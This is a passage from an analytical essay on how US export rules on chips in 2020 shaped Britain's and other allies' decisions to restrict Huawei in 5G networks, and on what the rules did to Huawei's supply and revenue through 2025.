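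How far ministers disguised that choice varies between documents. In the Commons, Dowden tied the purchase ban to the NCSC's advice and the removal to what MPs had asked for. A message to Conservative MPs, published by one of them, Richard Drax, attributed the removal both to their concerns and to "the new analysis from the NCSC". The UK government's press release did not mention the MPs and presented complete removal as following new NCSC advice. This is the kind of deflection Krolikowski and Hall describe, but they go too far in claiming that policymakers denied having any choice. Dowden repeatedly called the ban a decision, and told the House "We have not taken this decision lightly".

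Ministers can be defended well against the charge that they ignored their experts. The NCSC warned that replacing a large part of the national networks "in a short period of time" would be perilous, and that so much work would leave operators almost unable to improve their defences against other cyber threats. Ministers ordered a slower and smaller change, the removal of Huawei equipment from 5G over seven and a half years. The rebels had expected a 2024 deadline, according to The Independent, and Dowden argued for a longer period. He told MPs that the National Security Council had considered a faster timetable at length and had worried about the integrity of the network, according to Parallel Parliament.

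So the order was consistent with the NCSC's advice but did not follow from it, because nothing the agency published recommended removing installed 5G equipment. The government released only a summary of the advice, and the agency may have told ministers privately that a slow removal was acceptable. That would mean the decision was safe, but it would not explain why ministers wanted it.

Ministers gave fuller reasons in October 2022, when they made the policy binding on 35 operators. The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* argues that 5G would be more important by 2027 and that more reliable alternative suppliers should be available by then. It adds that operators could maintain Huawei's equipment only from stocks of spares that the American rule had not affected, which the government expected to be too small after 2027. This does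 link removal to the chip rule, and it is reasonable up to a point, since equipment is hard to maintain without trusted replacement parts. But the government conceded that the stocks might outlast the deadline, and justified a fixed date partly as giving the market certainty.

A companion document, the UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022), defends the 2027 deadline by citing the growing importance of 5G and the risks posed by Huawei, without mentioning the American rule. It also reverses the reasoning of 2020, when Dowden justified the purchase ban by the sanctions and added the removal requirement afterwards. The document describes helping to phase Huawei out as the "primary function" of the purchase cut-off, and keeping out equipment affected by the sanctions as an additional benefit.

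The legal order also contains a separate ban on equipment that Huawei had altered because of the American rule. This ban covers every network except fibre access, where operators could keep what they had already installed. If the rule had been the government's only concern, this ban would have been enough for 5G. There is a practical case for a broader ban on purchases, because several operators told the government they could not tell which equipment had been altered, and a purchase date is much easier to check. That reasoning does not justify banning base stations installed before the rule existed.

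The rule therefore explains the purchase ban reasonably well, but Parliament better explains the decision to set a removal date. The technical reason for banning new equipment was probably both true and convenient.

### Beijing's own conduct

A related view is that China's own behaviour lost Huawei its markets. In a July 2020 essay for The American Interest, one commentator argued that Beijing had been too impatient to win countries over, and that when encouragement did not work, its diplomats "simply grew more aggressive and desperate". The Chinese ambassador to Britain had warned in 2019 that excluding Huawei would send a "bad signal" and that Chinese investment might suffer. The commentator argued that Covid also contributed indirectly, by letting governments put off 5G spending for a year, by which time Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung could match Huawei more closely on price and quality.

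This view helps explain why the revolt grew. The rebels' objections to Huawei's engineering and ownership changed little between March and May, but Covid and Hong Kong, both of which Lister named, gave other MPs new reasons to join. However, 38 Conservatives had rebelled before Beijing announced the Hong Kong law. Every other ally also watched the same events. The essay's prediction that France and Germany would soon follow was at best premature for Germany, where Chinese suppliers still provided more than half the 5G access network in 2022.

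Dowden would not say how much any of this had mattered. When a Labour MP asked whether abuses in Hong Kong and against the Uyghurs had played no part in the decision, Dowden replied that the National Security Council had considered relations with China, but that he could not go into detail in the Commons.

### Britain without the rule

If the Commerce Department had left its export rules alone in May 2020, the NCSC would have had no new reason to withdraw its assurance, but Dowden would still have had to bring Parliament a bill that 50 Conservatives might have amended. Johnson could have delayed the bill or risked losing the vote. More likely, he would have offered the rebels an end date. The government had already said it wanted to reach a point where no operator needed a high-risk vendor, and setting a timetable for that would have been an ordinary concession. A timetable might also have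 helped in Washington. City A.M.'s *US presses Downing Street again in ‘frank’ talks over Huawei* reported that, after American officials met Johnson's advisers in February, a source spoke of "a landing zone out of this" if Downing Street made a firm commitment.

A ban on purchases within months is harder to imagine. Ministers would have had to publicly overrule the NCSC, whose advice they had just used to defend the cap, and accept another year's delay to 5G. American persuasion probably would not have changed the agency's mind either. After a White House delegation spent five hours with GCHQ officials in 2019, British intelligence still maintained that it could manage the risk, according to a book described in the South China Morning Post's *Behind-the-scenes book reveals US-Britain battle over Huawei 5G*. Without the rule, Britain would probably have promised to phase Huawei out, but more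 slowly and perhaps not in 2020.

That is a guess, and it is hard to do better because the chip rule, Beijing's announcement of the Hong Kong law and the first reports of a British reversal all came within little more than a week.

Government papers could settle much of the question. Drafts of the telecoms bill from before 15 May would show whether ministers were already considering an end date. The instructions Johnson's office sent in the following week would show whether it asked the NCSC an open question or wanted support for a ban it had already chosen. The NCSC's full advice would show what the agency thought of a seven-year removal, and the minutes of 14 July might record why ministers wanted one. British government papers normally become public after 20 years, so most of these should appear around 2040, except any the government withholds on security grounds.

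## What the timing of other allied decisions shows

The chip rules of May and August 2020 affected all of Huawei's customers at the same time. They can help explain why governments hardened their policies after May 2020, but they can't by themselves explain why Sweden banned Huawei that October while German operators kept buying from it for years.

Economists call such an event a common shock. A simple model shows why it is hard to test:

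$$D_{ct}=a_c+\delta R_t+\theta E_cR_t+u_{ct}$$

Here $D_{ct}$ is how strongly country $c$ is inclined to exclude Huawei at time $t$, and $a_c$ is its long-standing distrust of the company. $R_t$ is 0 before the rule and 1 after it, so $\delta$ is the push that every country receives. $E_c$ is a country's special exposure, such as Britain's reliance on inspecting Huawei's products, and $\theta$ is how strongly this exposure adds to the push. $u_{ct}$ is everything else. $\delta$ cancels out when comparing how much two countries' inclinations changed, because it is the same for both.

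An equal push can still have different results in different countries. Suppose a government bans Huawei once its inclination to do so passes 100 on some scale. A push of 10 would then produce a ban in a country that started at 95 but no visible change in one that started at 60. The difference in outcome would come from the countries' starting points, which the rule did not determine.

The chip rule cannot explain bans on Huawei that came before May 2020. Timing alone does not show that the rule caused later bans, because the pandemic and the Hong Kong security law affected every ally in the same months. The reasons governments gave therefore matter as much as the dates.

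| Ally | Decision | Position before 15 May 2020 | Main reason given | Chip supply named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | August 2018: 5G ban | Already banned | Foreign governments could direct suppliers | No |
| Japan | December 2018: unannounced exclusion | Already excluded | Security risk | No |
| Poland | September 2019: declaration with the US | Principles agreed, rules pending | Foreign control of suppliers | No |
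| Britain | July 2020: purchase ban and removal | 35% cap | Loss of assurance after the US rule | Yes |
| France | July 2020: short licences for Huawei | No ban, but out of the core | National independence | No, but individual decisions are secret |
| Belgium | October 2020: main operators choose Nokia | Operators used Huawei | None from the government | No |
| Italy | October 2020: veto of one Huawei core contract | Case-by-case approval | National security | Not publicly |
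| Sweden | October 2020: ban in spectrum licences | No exclusion | Chinese espionage | No |
| Romania | June 2021: law on approving suppliers | Memorandum with the US | Foreign control of suppliers | No |
| Canada | May 2022: ban and removal | Review under way | Foreign control of suppliers | Indirectly |
| Germany | July 2024: partial phase-out | No exclusion | Security and dependence | No |

### Allies that moved first

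Australia acted almost nine months before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. On 23 August 2018, ministers Mitch Fifield and Scott Morrison warned of suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" and said officials had found no combination of technical controls that would reduce the risk enough. The British government, by contrast, thought until July 2020 that inspection could make the risk from Huawei tolerable. Australia had no such inspection arrangement for the change in Huawei's chips to disrupt.

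Japan excluded Huawei in less than a week in December 2018. According to Krolikowski and Hall, the government announced on 10 December that its own purchasing would take account of security risks as well as price. The major carriers soon declared that they would not use Huawei in their 5G networks. On 14 December the communications ministry published its conditions for allocating 5G frequencies, which required carriers to heed the purchasing policy and guard against "supply-chain risk". The phrase appears to refer to compromised equipment rather than shortages, since Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had spoken days earlier of equipment with "malicious capabilities".

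Japan could move this fast partly because its government allocates frequencies to carriers directly. Britain and Germany auction theirs, so their governments lacked that influence over carriers. SoftBank, the only big Japanese carrier with Huawei equipment in its 4G base stations, bore much of the cost. It was listing its mobile business on the stock market that month, and investors' worries about the cost of replacing Huawei's equipment hurt the share price.

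New Zealand's security services also blocked Huawei from 5G on national security grounds, without a general ban on Chinese suppliers. Parsons, in *The Policy and Political Implications of ‘Securing Canada’s Telecommunications Systems’*, interprets this as a way for New Zealand to show its independence from Australia and the United States while addressing the same security concern.

Poland and Romania fit the alliance view better than any of these. Both signed 5G security documents with Washington in the late summer of 2019, agreeing to consider whether a foreign government controlled a supplier. Romania made this commitment nine months before the chip rule but did not turn its memorandum into law until June 2021, so the law's date alone would make its decision look like it came after the rule.

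### The European timetable

Much of what EU governments did in 2020 was part of a process that began before the Entity listing. The European Commission (2020) dates it to 26 March 2019, when it asked member states to assess the risks in their networks and agree on common measures. They completed a joint assessment that October and the 5G toolbox in January 2020. According to EUbusiness, the Commission then asked them to take steps to implement the toolbox by 30 April 2020, two weeks before the May rule, and to report jointly by 30 June.

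The toolbox already contained the main measure that governments later used against Huawei. In the NIS Cooperation Group's *Cybersecurity of 5G networks* (2020), national authorities recommended restricting high-risk suppliers, and excluding them where necessary, in the sensitive parts of a network. They counted the radio access network as well as the core among those parts.

The EU's 5G toolbox also listed a supplier's "ability to assure supply" among the factors for judging risk, alongside foreign interference and the quality of its products. In October 2019, EU governments had considered what would happen if another country's trade sanctions stopped a supplier from delivering equipment or updates. They foresaw that the supplier might then put delivery ahead of security, which is close to what the NCSC feared in summer 2020 about Huawei's redesigned products.

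European governments therefore already had a place to cite the American rule, which makes it more significant that so few did. One reason may be that the toolbox treated dependence on a single supplier as a separate risk from foreign interference and recommended that operators buy from several companies. A ban on Huawei makes that harder because it leaves fewer companies to choose from.

The NIS Cooperation Group reported that many EU member states were still working on their 5G security measures in July 2020. Some would have announced decisions that autumn regardless of US restrictions on Huawei's chip supply.

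### France's unpublished licences

France's policy hardened within weeks of the American rule, as Britain's did, but it rested on an older law. Deputies received the bill in February 2019 and it became law that August. It requires operators to get the prime minister's authorisation, which lasts up to eight years, before running 5G equipment.

The prime minister may refuse if there is a serious risk to defence or national security because the operator cannot guarantee, among other things, the network's integrity and availability. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-882 QPC du 5 février 2021* (2021) explains that he must also consider whether a state outside the EU controls or interferes with the operator or its suppliers. The law does not list chip supply or American sanctions as grounds for refusal, but they could arguably count if they prevented a supplier from delivering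 spare parts and so threatened the network's availability.

French officials had not seemed eager to exclude Huawei. A June 2019 report for the Sénat stated that the bill was not meant to ban the company. Guillaume Poupard, head of the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, said in January 2020 that there was no "smoking gun" in Europe, according to Bloomberg's *No Huawei ‘Smoking Gun’ Seen in Europe, French Cyber Chief Says* (2020). In March, sources were still describing a policy of keeping Huawei out of the core network without banning it, according to Reuters' *France won't ban Huawei, but encouraging 5G telcos to avoid it* (2020).

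In July, Poupard announced that operators already using Huawei would get licences of three to eight years, and urged the others not to start. Rosemain and Barzic (2020), in *French limits on Huawei 5G equipment amount to de facto ban*, reported that most of the Huawei licences ran for three or five years, while most for Ericsson and Nokia ran for eight. Officials had also told operators informally that they would not renew the Huawei licences. Since a network takes at least eight years to earn back its cost, granting three years "amounts to a flat refusal", according to one source.

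Poupard's public statements do not show that the chip rule caused the change. On 27 May, twelve days after the rule took effect, a deputy asked him whether France had settled the Huawei question. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 54* (2020) records that he answered by discussing sovereignty, not the rule. He said France had to decide which parts of its networks it must control and which it could buy, "including from Huawei". In a July interview reported by Reuters, he again explained the policy as protecting French independence, and said that the risk was "not the same with European suppliers as with non-Europeans".

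The individual licensing decisions might contain other reasons, but the government did not publish them, and Huawei had not seen them either. Its French representative, Linda Han, told deputies in November 2020 that the company did not know whether the decisions amounted to a refusal, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2020). The informal warnings also came over "recent months", so some may predate the rule. The chip rule could have influenced France, but the only public evidence is that the dates are close.

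### Canada's seventh paragraph

Canada is the only ally besides Britain whose official reasons for restricting Huawei clearly include the effects of cutting off its chip supply. On 19 May 2022 it announced that operators would have to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from 5G networks by June 2024 and from 4G networks by the end of 2027.

The Government of Canada's *Policy Statement* (2022, para. 7) mentions "growing restrictions on access to certain components". The government wrote that if suppliers switched from well-known components to others, Canada would find it increasingly difficult to test their equipment thoroughly. The NCSC made the same argument at greater length. The Canadian statement does not name the United States or its export rules, but those are very likely the restrictions it meant.

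Like Britain, Canada was exposed. It had kept Huawei out of the sensitive parts of its older networks and required independent laboratories to test the company's equipment before operators installed it elsewhere. The model at the start of this section would predict extra pressure on such a country.

Parsons suggests that Canada may have acted "principally" because of the American restrictions, which goes further than the government's statement supports. Before discussing components, the government gave two other reasons: that foreign governments could compel Huawei and ZTE to act against Canadian law, and that Canada's closest allies shared this concern. Its phrase about "extrajudicial directions" is almost the same as one Australian ministers used in 2018, before the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips. In the Government of Canada's *Statement from Minister Champagne on telecommunications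 security* (2022), François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, credited a review by the security agencies and consultation with allies. Difficulty in testing new products also does not explain the removal of 4G equipment that laboratories had already passed.

The Government of Canada still used the testing argument after the announcement. Its *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025) repeat the argument in one sentence, after mentioning the risk of direction by foreign governments.

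The chip rule cannot explain Canada's two-year delay in banning Huawei. Fear for two Canadians held in China is probably a better explanation than anything in the Export Administration Regulations. China detained them in December 2018, days after Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief on an American warrant. In 2019 the public safety minister promised that a decision would follow that year's election. In late 2020 the opposition passed a motion asking for a ban by the end of the year, and the government let the deadline pass. China released the two Canadians in September 2021, and the ban came eight months later.

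### The autumn of 2020, and Germany

Sweden's telecoms regulator barred Huawei and ZTE from the networks of companies bidding for 5G frequencies on 20 October 2020. It applied a security test for radio licences that had come into force that January, and relied on advice from the Swedish armed forces and security service. The advice concerned espionage and the Chinese state's influence over companies, although the timing fits the chip view because the August rule had just cut off Huawei's last sources of advanced chips. Protectionism is an obvious suspicion because Ericsson is Swedish, but its chief executive, Börje Ekholm, publicly criticised the ban, perhaps because the company had a large business in China to lose.

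In October 2020 the Italian government vetoed a contract for the operator Fastweb to buy core equipment from Huawei. It did not then impose a general ban, and in May 2021, a year after the first chip rule, it let Vodafone's Italian business use Huawei equipment in its 5G access network, subject to conditions. In Belgium, the operators rather than the government made the decision. The two largest mobile operators, Proximus and Orange Belgium, chose Nokia to replace Huawei in October 2020.

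Germany waited until July 2024, when its government agreed with operators that they would remove Chinese components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026 and replace the Chinese systems that manage their access networks by the end of 2029. Ministers spoke of security and of avoiding one-sided dependence. Germany had learned about dependence much more painfully from Russia's cut in gas supplies in 2022 than from Huawei's chip shortage.

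### What operators said and did

A shortage would leave operators with half-built networks, so they had more reason than governments to fear one. Yet the large European operators mostly talked about politics and cost.

Deutsche Telekom paused its 5G equipment purchases in December 2019 until the German government clarified its rules. In February 2020 Vodafone's chief executive, Nick Read, responded to the EU toolbox and Britain's January decision by announcing that the company would remove Huawei from its European core networks, at a cost of about €200 million over five years. BT's chief executive, Philip Jansen, raised the loss of supply in a BBC interview on 13 July 2020, but as something a British ban might cause rather than as an effect of the American rule. He warned that an abrupt break with Huawei could cause outages and stop software updates.

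Huawei had made about half of the mobile networks of the French operators Bouygues Telecom and SFR. The operators objected to the cost of losing Huawei for 5G, because they would have to replace their older equipment too. They challenged the licensing law in court, arguing that it breached their property rights and legitimate expectations. The Conseil d'État's *5G* records that they lost, though the judges accepted that the state might owe compensation to an operator that suffered serious losses.

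The timing is most suggestive in Canada. Telus had planned to start its 5G network with Huawei radio equipment, according to Tech Newsday's *Huawei, ZTE to be banned from Canada’s 5G/4G networks*. On 2 June 2020, less than three weeks after the chip rule, it named Ericsson and Nokia as its 5G suppliers instead, and its rival Bell named Ericsson the same day. Contracts of this size take months to negotiate, so the talks probably began before the rule, though it may have helped to conclude them. When the government announced a ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment two years later, ministers said that the "vast majority" of Canadian 4G and 5G networks had none.

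Operators' purchases are better evidence of their expectations about Huawei's supply than their statements, because operators that opposed a ban had good reason to keep any doubts about supply to themselves. Chinese suppliers still provided most of Germany's 5G access network in 2022, Telefónica remained a large customer, and Vodafone sought permission to use Huawei in Italy. These companies evidently did not expect Huawei to run out of equipment soon. Their purchases do not show that they saw no risk, however, since they may have been relying on Huawei's stockpile and had money tied up in its older base stations.

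### ZTE as a check

Allied decisions on ZTE help separate the effect of the chip restrictions on Huawei, which all these governments faced at once, from other reasons for a ban. Footnote 1 applied to Huawei and its affiliates but not to ZTE, so foreign foundries could keep making ZTE's chips. A government that acted only because Huawei had lost its chips would have had no reason to ban ZTE at the same time.

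Japan, Sweden, Canada and Germany all restricted both Huawei and ZTE. Britain's July 2020 decision covered only Huawei, because the NCSC had already advised operators in 2018 not to use ZTE, for its own reasons. Perhaps some governments expected Washington to cut off ZTE next, as it had in 2018. Canada came close to saying so when it wrote that testing would become harder for "a number of potential suppliers", but the Swedish and German announcements contain no similar statement.

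Britain is therefore the only ally in the table where chip denial clearly prompted the decision, though Canada is a partial second case. Poland and Romania support the alliance view most clearly, because they made written commitments to the United States in 2019. Australia and Japan fit the milder version of that view, in which allies see the same danger. Sweden does too, if one counts it as an ally even though it had not yet joined NATO. Domestic politics explains the length of Canada's delay, and probably of Germany's, better than it explains why either finally acted.

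Italy and Belgium fit none of the three views well. Italy's government blocked one contract and approved another, though the chip rules and the alliance were the same in both cases. Existing investments may partly explain this unevenness. In *Varieties of public-private co-governance on cybersecurity within the digital trade*, Huang, Deegan and colleagues argue that the size of Huawei's business in a country affects how costly its government thinks restrictions would be.

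France is the ally that least fits an explanation based on loyalty to Washington. It restricted Huawei as Washington wanted, and when the chip view would predict. But in the hearing where Poupard discussed Huawei, he also warned deputies against relying on Zoom and Palantir, both American, and told them that France had no friends in espionage.

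## What the rules did to Huawei's supply and business

Huawei was still receiving chips in the summer of 2020, so governments' worries about its supply were guesses about the future. Huawei then ran short of advanced chips for phones and lost more than half of its consumer revenue in two years. There is little sign that it ran short of network equipment, which had been American officials' original concern.

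### The last shipments

TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors on 16 July 2020 that the foundry had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May, when the first chip rule took effect, and did not plan to ship to it after 14 September. Huawei, buying through HiSilicon, is generally taken to be the unnamed customer that TSMC's annual report for 2019 lists as its second largest, with 14 per cent of revenue. TSMC's sales still grew in 2020 because other customers took over the capacity Huawei had used.

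In August, Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, said that production of its Kirin phone processors would stop on 15 September. The August rule then blocked the obvious alternative, buying other companies' chips. *'A real uphill battle'* (Chan, 2020) says that Samsung and SK hynix, the South Korean companies that dominate the memory chip market, reportedly said they would stop supplying Huawei on the same date. It also quotes Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, as saying that Huawei's supply chain had gone from "restricted" to "almost totally shut off".

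The 2019 listing had done much less damage. Fuller (2021), in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, argues that the officials who pushed for it expected it to cripple Huawei, as a similar cutoff had nearly crippled ZTE. They came from the national security side of government and did not know BIS's regulations well enough to see how much it would leave untouched. The listing's first effects were mainly on software. New Huawei phones lost Google's app store, which few buyers outside China would do without.

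Huawei still shipped 240 million phones in 2019, 16.5 per cent more than the year before, according to KrASIA's *Huawei reports 19.1% revenue growth in 2019*. Chinese buyers, who did not use Google's services, more than replaced the customers it lost elsewhere. Huawei reported that its consumer revenue grew by 34 per cent that year. The business kept growing after it lost Google's services and shrank only after it lost its chip supply, which makes the effects of the two losses easier to separate.

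### Revenue from 2019 to 2025

Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange, but it publishes annual accounts that KPMG audits. Until 2022 it reported sales to phone companies as "carrier" revenue. That year it introduced a broader category, "ICT infrastructure", which also includes sales of equipment to other businesses and governments. The two series overlap only in 2022, so readers can compare the direction of their trends but not the amounts.

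| Year | Total revenue (billion yuan) | Phones and other consumer devices | Carrier | ICT infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | 467.3 | 296.7 | – |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 482.9 | 302.6 | – |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 243.4 | 281.5 | – |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 214.5 | 284.0 | 354.0 |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 251.5 | – | 362.0 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 339.0 | – | 369.9 |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 344.5 | – | 375.0 |

The 2023 segment figures are the ones Huawei first published. It later revised them down slightly, to 245.1 billion yuan for consumer devices and 352.8 billion for infrastructure.

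Huawei's total revenue fell by 255 billion yuan in 2021, and the consumer business accounted for 94 per cent of the fall. Consumer revenue halved, while carrier revenue fell by 7 per cent. Huawei's share of the world smartphone market dropped from 15 per cent in 2020 to 3 per cent in 2021, and its share in China from 31 to 10 per cent, according to The Heritage Foundation's *Winning the Tech Battle With China* (2022).

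Net profit gives a misleading picture of those years. It rose by 76 per cent in 2021, to 113.7 billion yuan, despite the restrictions on chips. Huawei's *Annual Report 2021* attributes the rise mainly to the sale of parts of the business, along with better operations and a more profitable mix of products. Without other income, which jumped from 0.7 to 60.8 billion yuan, operating profit fell from about 72 billion yuan in 2020 to 61 billion in 2021. By the same measure, it was 42 billion in 2023 and, according to figures in Huawei's *Annual Report 2024*, 71 billion a year later. Much of the money in between went to research and development, which rose from 15.9 per cent of revenue in 2020 to 25.1 per cent in 2022.

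### Why network sales held up

Making phones uses up chips far faster than making base stations. If Huawei built a million base stations in a year with 20 advanced chips in each, it would need 20 million chips, a twelfth of what 240 million phones need at one main processor each. A stockpile that would last the phone business a month could supply base stations for a year. Phone makers also have to release a faster model every year, whereas operators will keep buying the same base station design for several years.

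Triolo predicted in September 2020 that Huawei would run out of advanced phone chips early in 2021, and cited an estimate that it could make only 50 million phones that year. He thought base stations "might be able to last a little bit longer". Later in September, Guo Ping, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company had enough chips for its business customers but was still looking for a way to supply its phones.

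Huawei then cut its phone business to save chips. In November 2020 it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of dealers and other investors. Honor could buy chips again because it no longer belonged to a company on the Entity List, and Huawei no longer had to share its chip supply with the brand. CSIS reports that Huawei also sold its Intel-based server business, now called xFusion, and that the sales let it keep its stockpile for networks and expensive phones.

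Part of the fall in revenue in 2021 came from Huawei selling Honor rather than losing business. CSIS describes Honor as the majority of Huawei's consumer smartphone business, which seems too high. Huawei said that Honor shipped more than 70 million phones a year, which would be under a third of Huawei's 2019 total. Honor's phones were also cheaper than Huawei's own, so the sale explains only part of the halving. Huawei is unlikely to have sold the brand if it had been able to get chips for it.

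The timing of carrier sales is also evidence against a shortage. Sales in the first half of 2021 were 14.2 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Converge Digest, but sales for the whole year were only 7 per cent lower. These figures imply that second-half sales were about 1 per cent higher than a year earlier. If Huawei had been running out of chips for base stations, the decline should have got worse during the year.

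Huawei's inventories are weaker evidence of the same thing. They were worth 168 billion yuan at the end of 2020 and 161 billion a year later, despite the collapse in sales. But these totals cover everything from raw materials to finished equipment, plus some contract costs, so Huawei's stock of scarce chips could have shrunk even though the total barely changed.

Worldwide revenue can show only so much about Europe, because Huawei does not divide its carrier sales by region in these accounts. Sales in China could make up for losing Britain and Sweden altogether, and Huawei credited its steady carrier business at home to China's continuing 5G construction. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, its revenue from all products fell by 27 per cent in 2021. It had recovered to 161 billion yuan by 2025, still 11 per cent less than in 2020, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Slows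 to 2.2%*. Much of that loss must have come from phones, though the share is not known outside the company.

Huawei's assurances deserve some suspicion, since a supplier in its position would lose customers by admitting to a shortage. Guo wrote in the 2021 report that there had been "no interruptions in delivery or service", but also that the fight to survive was not over.

In early 2023, Nikkei Asia reported on a teardown of a small Huawei 5G base station by the Tokyo firm Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, which took the unit apart to identify its components. Chinese parts made up more than half of the component cost and American parts hardly any. In a larger unit that the firm examined in 2020, American parts had accounted for over a quarter of the cost. The comparison is rough because the two units were different products, but it suggests that Huawei had redesigned equipment around parts it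 could still get and had not relied only on stockpiled parts. A teardown of one unit cannot show how many Huawei could build or how long it could keep building them.

### Licences

American and foreign companies also continued to supply Huawei under licence, despite a presumption of denial. According to a Reuters analysis of Commerce Department documents, quoted by CSIS, Huawei's suppliers received 113 licences worth $61 billion between November 2020 and April 2021.

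The figure of $61 billion in licensed goods overstates what Huawei received. Huawei's entire cost of goods sold in 2021 was about 329 billion yuan, or $52 billion, so it could not have bought that much in licensed goods that year. A licence permits sales up to a certain value, normally over four years, and many suppliers never use the full amount. The Commerce Department made the same point when the figures came out.

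BIS granted the best-known licence under its milder policy on items below 5G. In November 2020 it allowed Qualcomm, the American designer of phone processors, to sell Huawei chips for 4G phones. Some of the P50 phones that Huawei launched in 2021 had a latest-generation Qualcomm processor that could connect only to 4G networks. Huawei could therefore sell a fast, expensive phone, but without the 5G that customers in China had come to expect. The totals do not show how much of the $61 billion BIS approved under this policy and how much it approved for other reasons.

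Intel also had a licence to sell laptop processors to Huawei. In January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term, the Commerce Department revoked several licences and told suppliers it meant to refuse many pending applications, but Intel kept selling Huawei laptop chips for another three years. The Biden administration gradually became stricter, and by early 2023 it had reportedly stopped approving most new licences.

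In April 2024 Huawei announced a laptop with a new Intel processor designed for AI, and Republican members of Congress complained. In May the Commerce Department confirmed that it had revoked some of the remaining licences to supply Huawei. Press reports named Intel and Qualcomm as the companies affected. By July the department had revoked eight licences that year. The effect on phones was small, because Huawei had its own 5G processors again by then and Qualcomm had already told investors it expected its sales to Huawei to end. Huawei's consumer revenue grew by 38 per cent in 2024.

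The licences make it harder to judge the rules' effect from Huawei's financial results. Some of the products Huawei sold after 2020 contained chips supplied under US licences, so stockpiling and Chinese ingenuity do not fully explain its survival. But the licences probably did little to keep the carrier business steady, because permission to buy 4G phone chips did not help Huawei make 5G base stations.

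### Seagate's disk drives

Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives and an important supplier to Huawei, kept shipping without a licence. Between August 2020 and September 2021 it sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives for about $1.1 billion. In April 2023 BIS announced that Seagate would pay a $300 million penalty, then the agency's largest of its kind.

The case shows how footnote 1, the special FDPR for Huawei, applies to a product other than a chip. Seagate made the drives outside the United States, so they were not of US origin. BIS then looked at the production lines, which used equipment derived from American technology under the codes listed in the footnote, including machines for inspecting disk surfaces. This equipment counted as a "major component" of the plant under the rule, so the drives were subject to the EAR. Seagate knew that Huawei was the buyer, so each shipment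 needed a licence.

According to BIS, Seagate had considered only the last stage of manufacture instead of the whole process. On that reading, an inspection machine used early in production would not count. The reading was not absurd in 2020, when BIS had not yet published its fuller explanation of what counts as a major component. But the world's other two hard drive makers, Western Digital and Toshiba, read the same text and stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate became Huawei's only hard drive supplier and signed a three-year agreement that gave it priority over Huawei's other suppliers.

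BIS put the penalty at more than twice the profit it thought Seagate had made on the sales. The company could pay in instalments over five years, had to submit to audits, and faced an export ban if it broke the terms. The penalty was a clear warning to other suppliers, but it came too late to affect the 13 months of drives Huawei had already received. BIS announced it more than two years after Seagate had openly said that it saw no obstacle to the trade.

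BIS could punish Seagate because Seagate is an American company with much to lose. The agency has far less power over a Chinese foundry that supplies Huawei inside China.

### The phone of August 2023

On 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone. HiSilicon had designed its processor, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made it on a 7-nanometre process. CSIS found the design at least equal to the best Western phone chips of the 7-nanometre generation, and was impressed that Huawei had put the 5G modem on the same piece of silicon as the processor.

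BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, with the stated aim of keeping it from making chips at 10 nanometres and below. But the presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely required" for such chips, and almost no items are. People in the industry told CSIS that sometimes more than 90 per cent of the equipment is the same as for less advanced chips. Equipment companies said so in their applications, and officials, bound by the text, often approved them. Between November 2020 and April 2021 SMIC's suppliers received 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion. According to CSIS's industry sources, officials usually refused equipment for SMIC's most advanced plants only from August 2021.

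The United States managed to keep only one machine from SMIC, ASML's extreme ultraviolet printer, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength to print finer patterns. It did so through an informal agreement with the Dutch government. But TSMC had begun mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018 with an older type of printer, and SMIC could do the same at greater cost. SMIC was selling simple 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022 at the latest. Phone processors are harder to make because they contain a lot of dense memory, and SMIC needed about another year of practice.

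Chinese state media overstated the case when they called the phone proof that American sanctions had failed. CSIS's industry sources estimated that Chinese equipment makers together could supply less than a tenth of the types of machine that a 7-nanometre plant needs, so SMIC must have used American ones. They also thought HiSilicon had most likely designed the chip with pirated American software. The phone's memory came from SK hynix, which said that it had stopped dealing with Huawei and was investigating. The processor belonged to a generation that Huawei had first sold in 2018, one behind the 5-nanometre chip from 2020 that was its last phone processor made by TSMC.

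The wording of the August 2020 rule covers chips that SMIC makes for Huawei with American machines, just as it covers chips from TSMC. Selling them without a licence would appear to break the rule, though CSIS was more cautious and wrote that it was not obvious which companies, if any, had violated US law. The rule had depended on foundries obeying it. TSMC had a strong reason to comply even without monitoring, because it had American customers and suppliers. SMIC had less reason to, since it was already on the Entity List and had the Chinese government's backing.

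Huawei was able to sell phones again before SMIC had caught up with TSMC, because many Chinese buyers were content with a chip some years behind the best. Two earlier judgments had assumed that it couldn't. Triolo said in 2020 that Huawei had "nowhere to turn" and that no Chinese champion would come to its rescue. The Heritage Foundation declared in May 2022 that "Huawei's failure shows China's inability to reach technological self-reliance", at most two months before SMIC's first 7-nanometre chips came to light. Both were right about the gap between SMIC and TSMC.

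### Huawei in 2026

CSIS concluded in 2023 that the effects of the Huawei controls were "rapidly coming to an end". Huawei's total revenue supports this. Huawei (2026) reported revenue of 880.9 billion yuan for 2025, about 1 per cent below its 2020 record, as Deccan Herald's *China's Huawei Technologies posts 2.2% growth in annual revenue* also notes. Baptista reported for Reuters that revenue grew by another 9.6 per cent in the first half of 2026, to 467.8 billion yuan.

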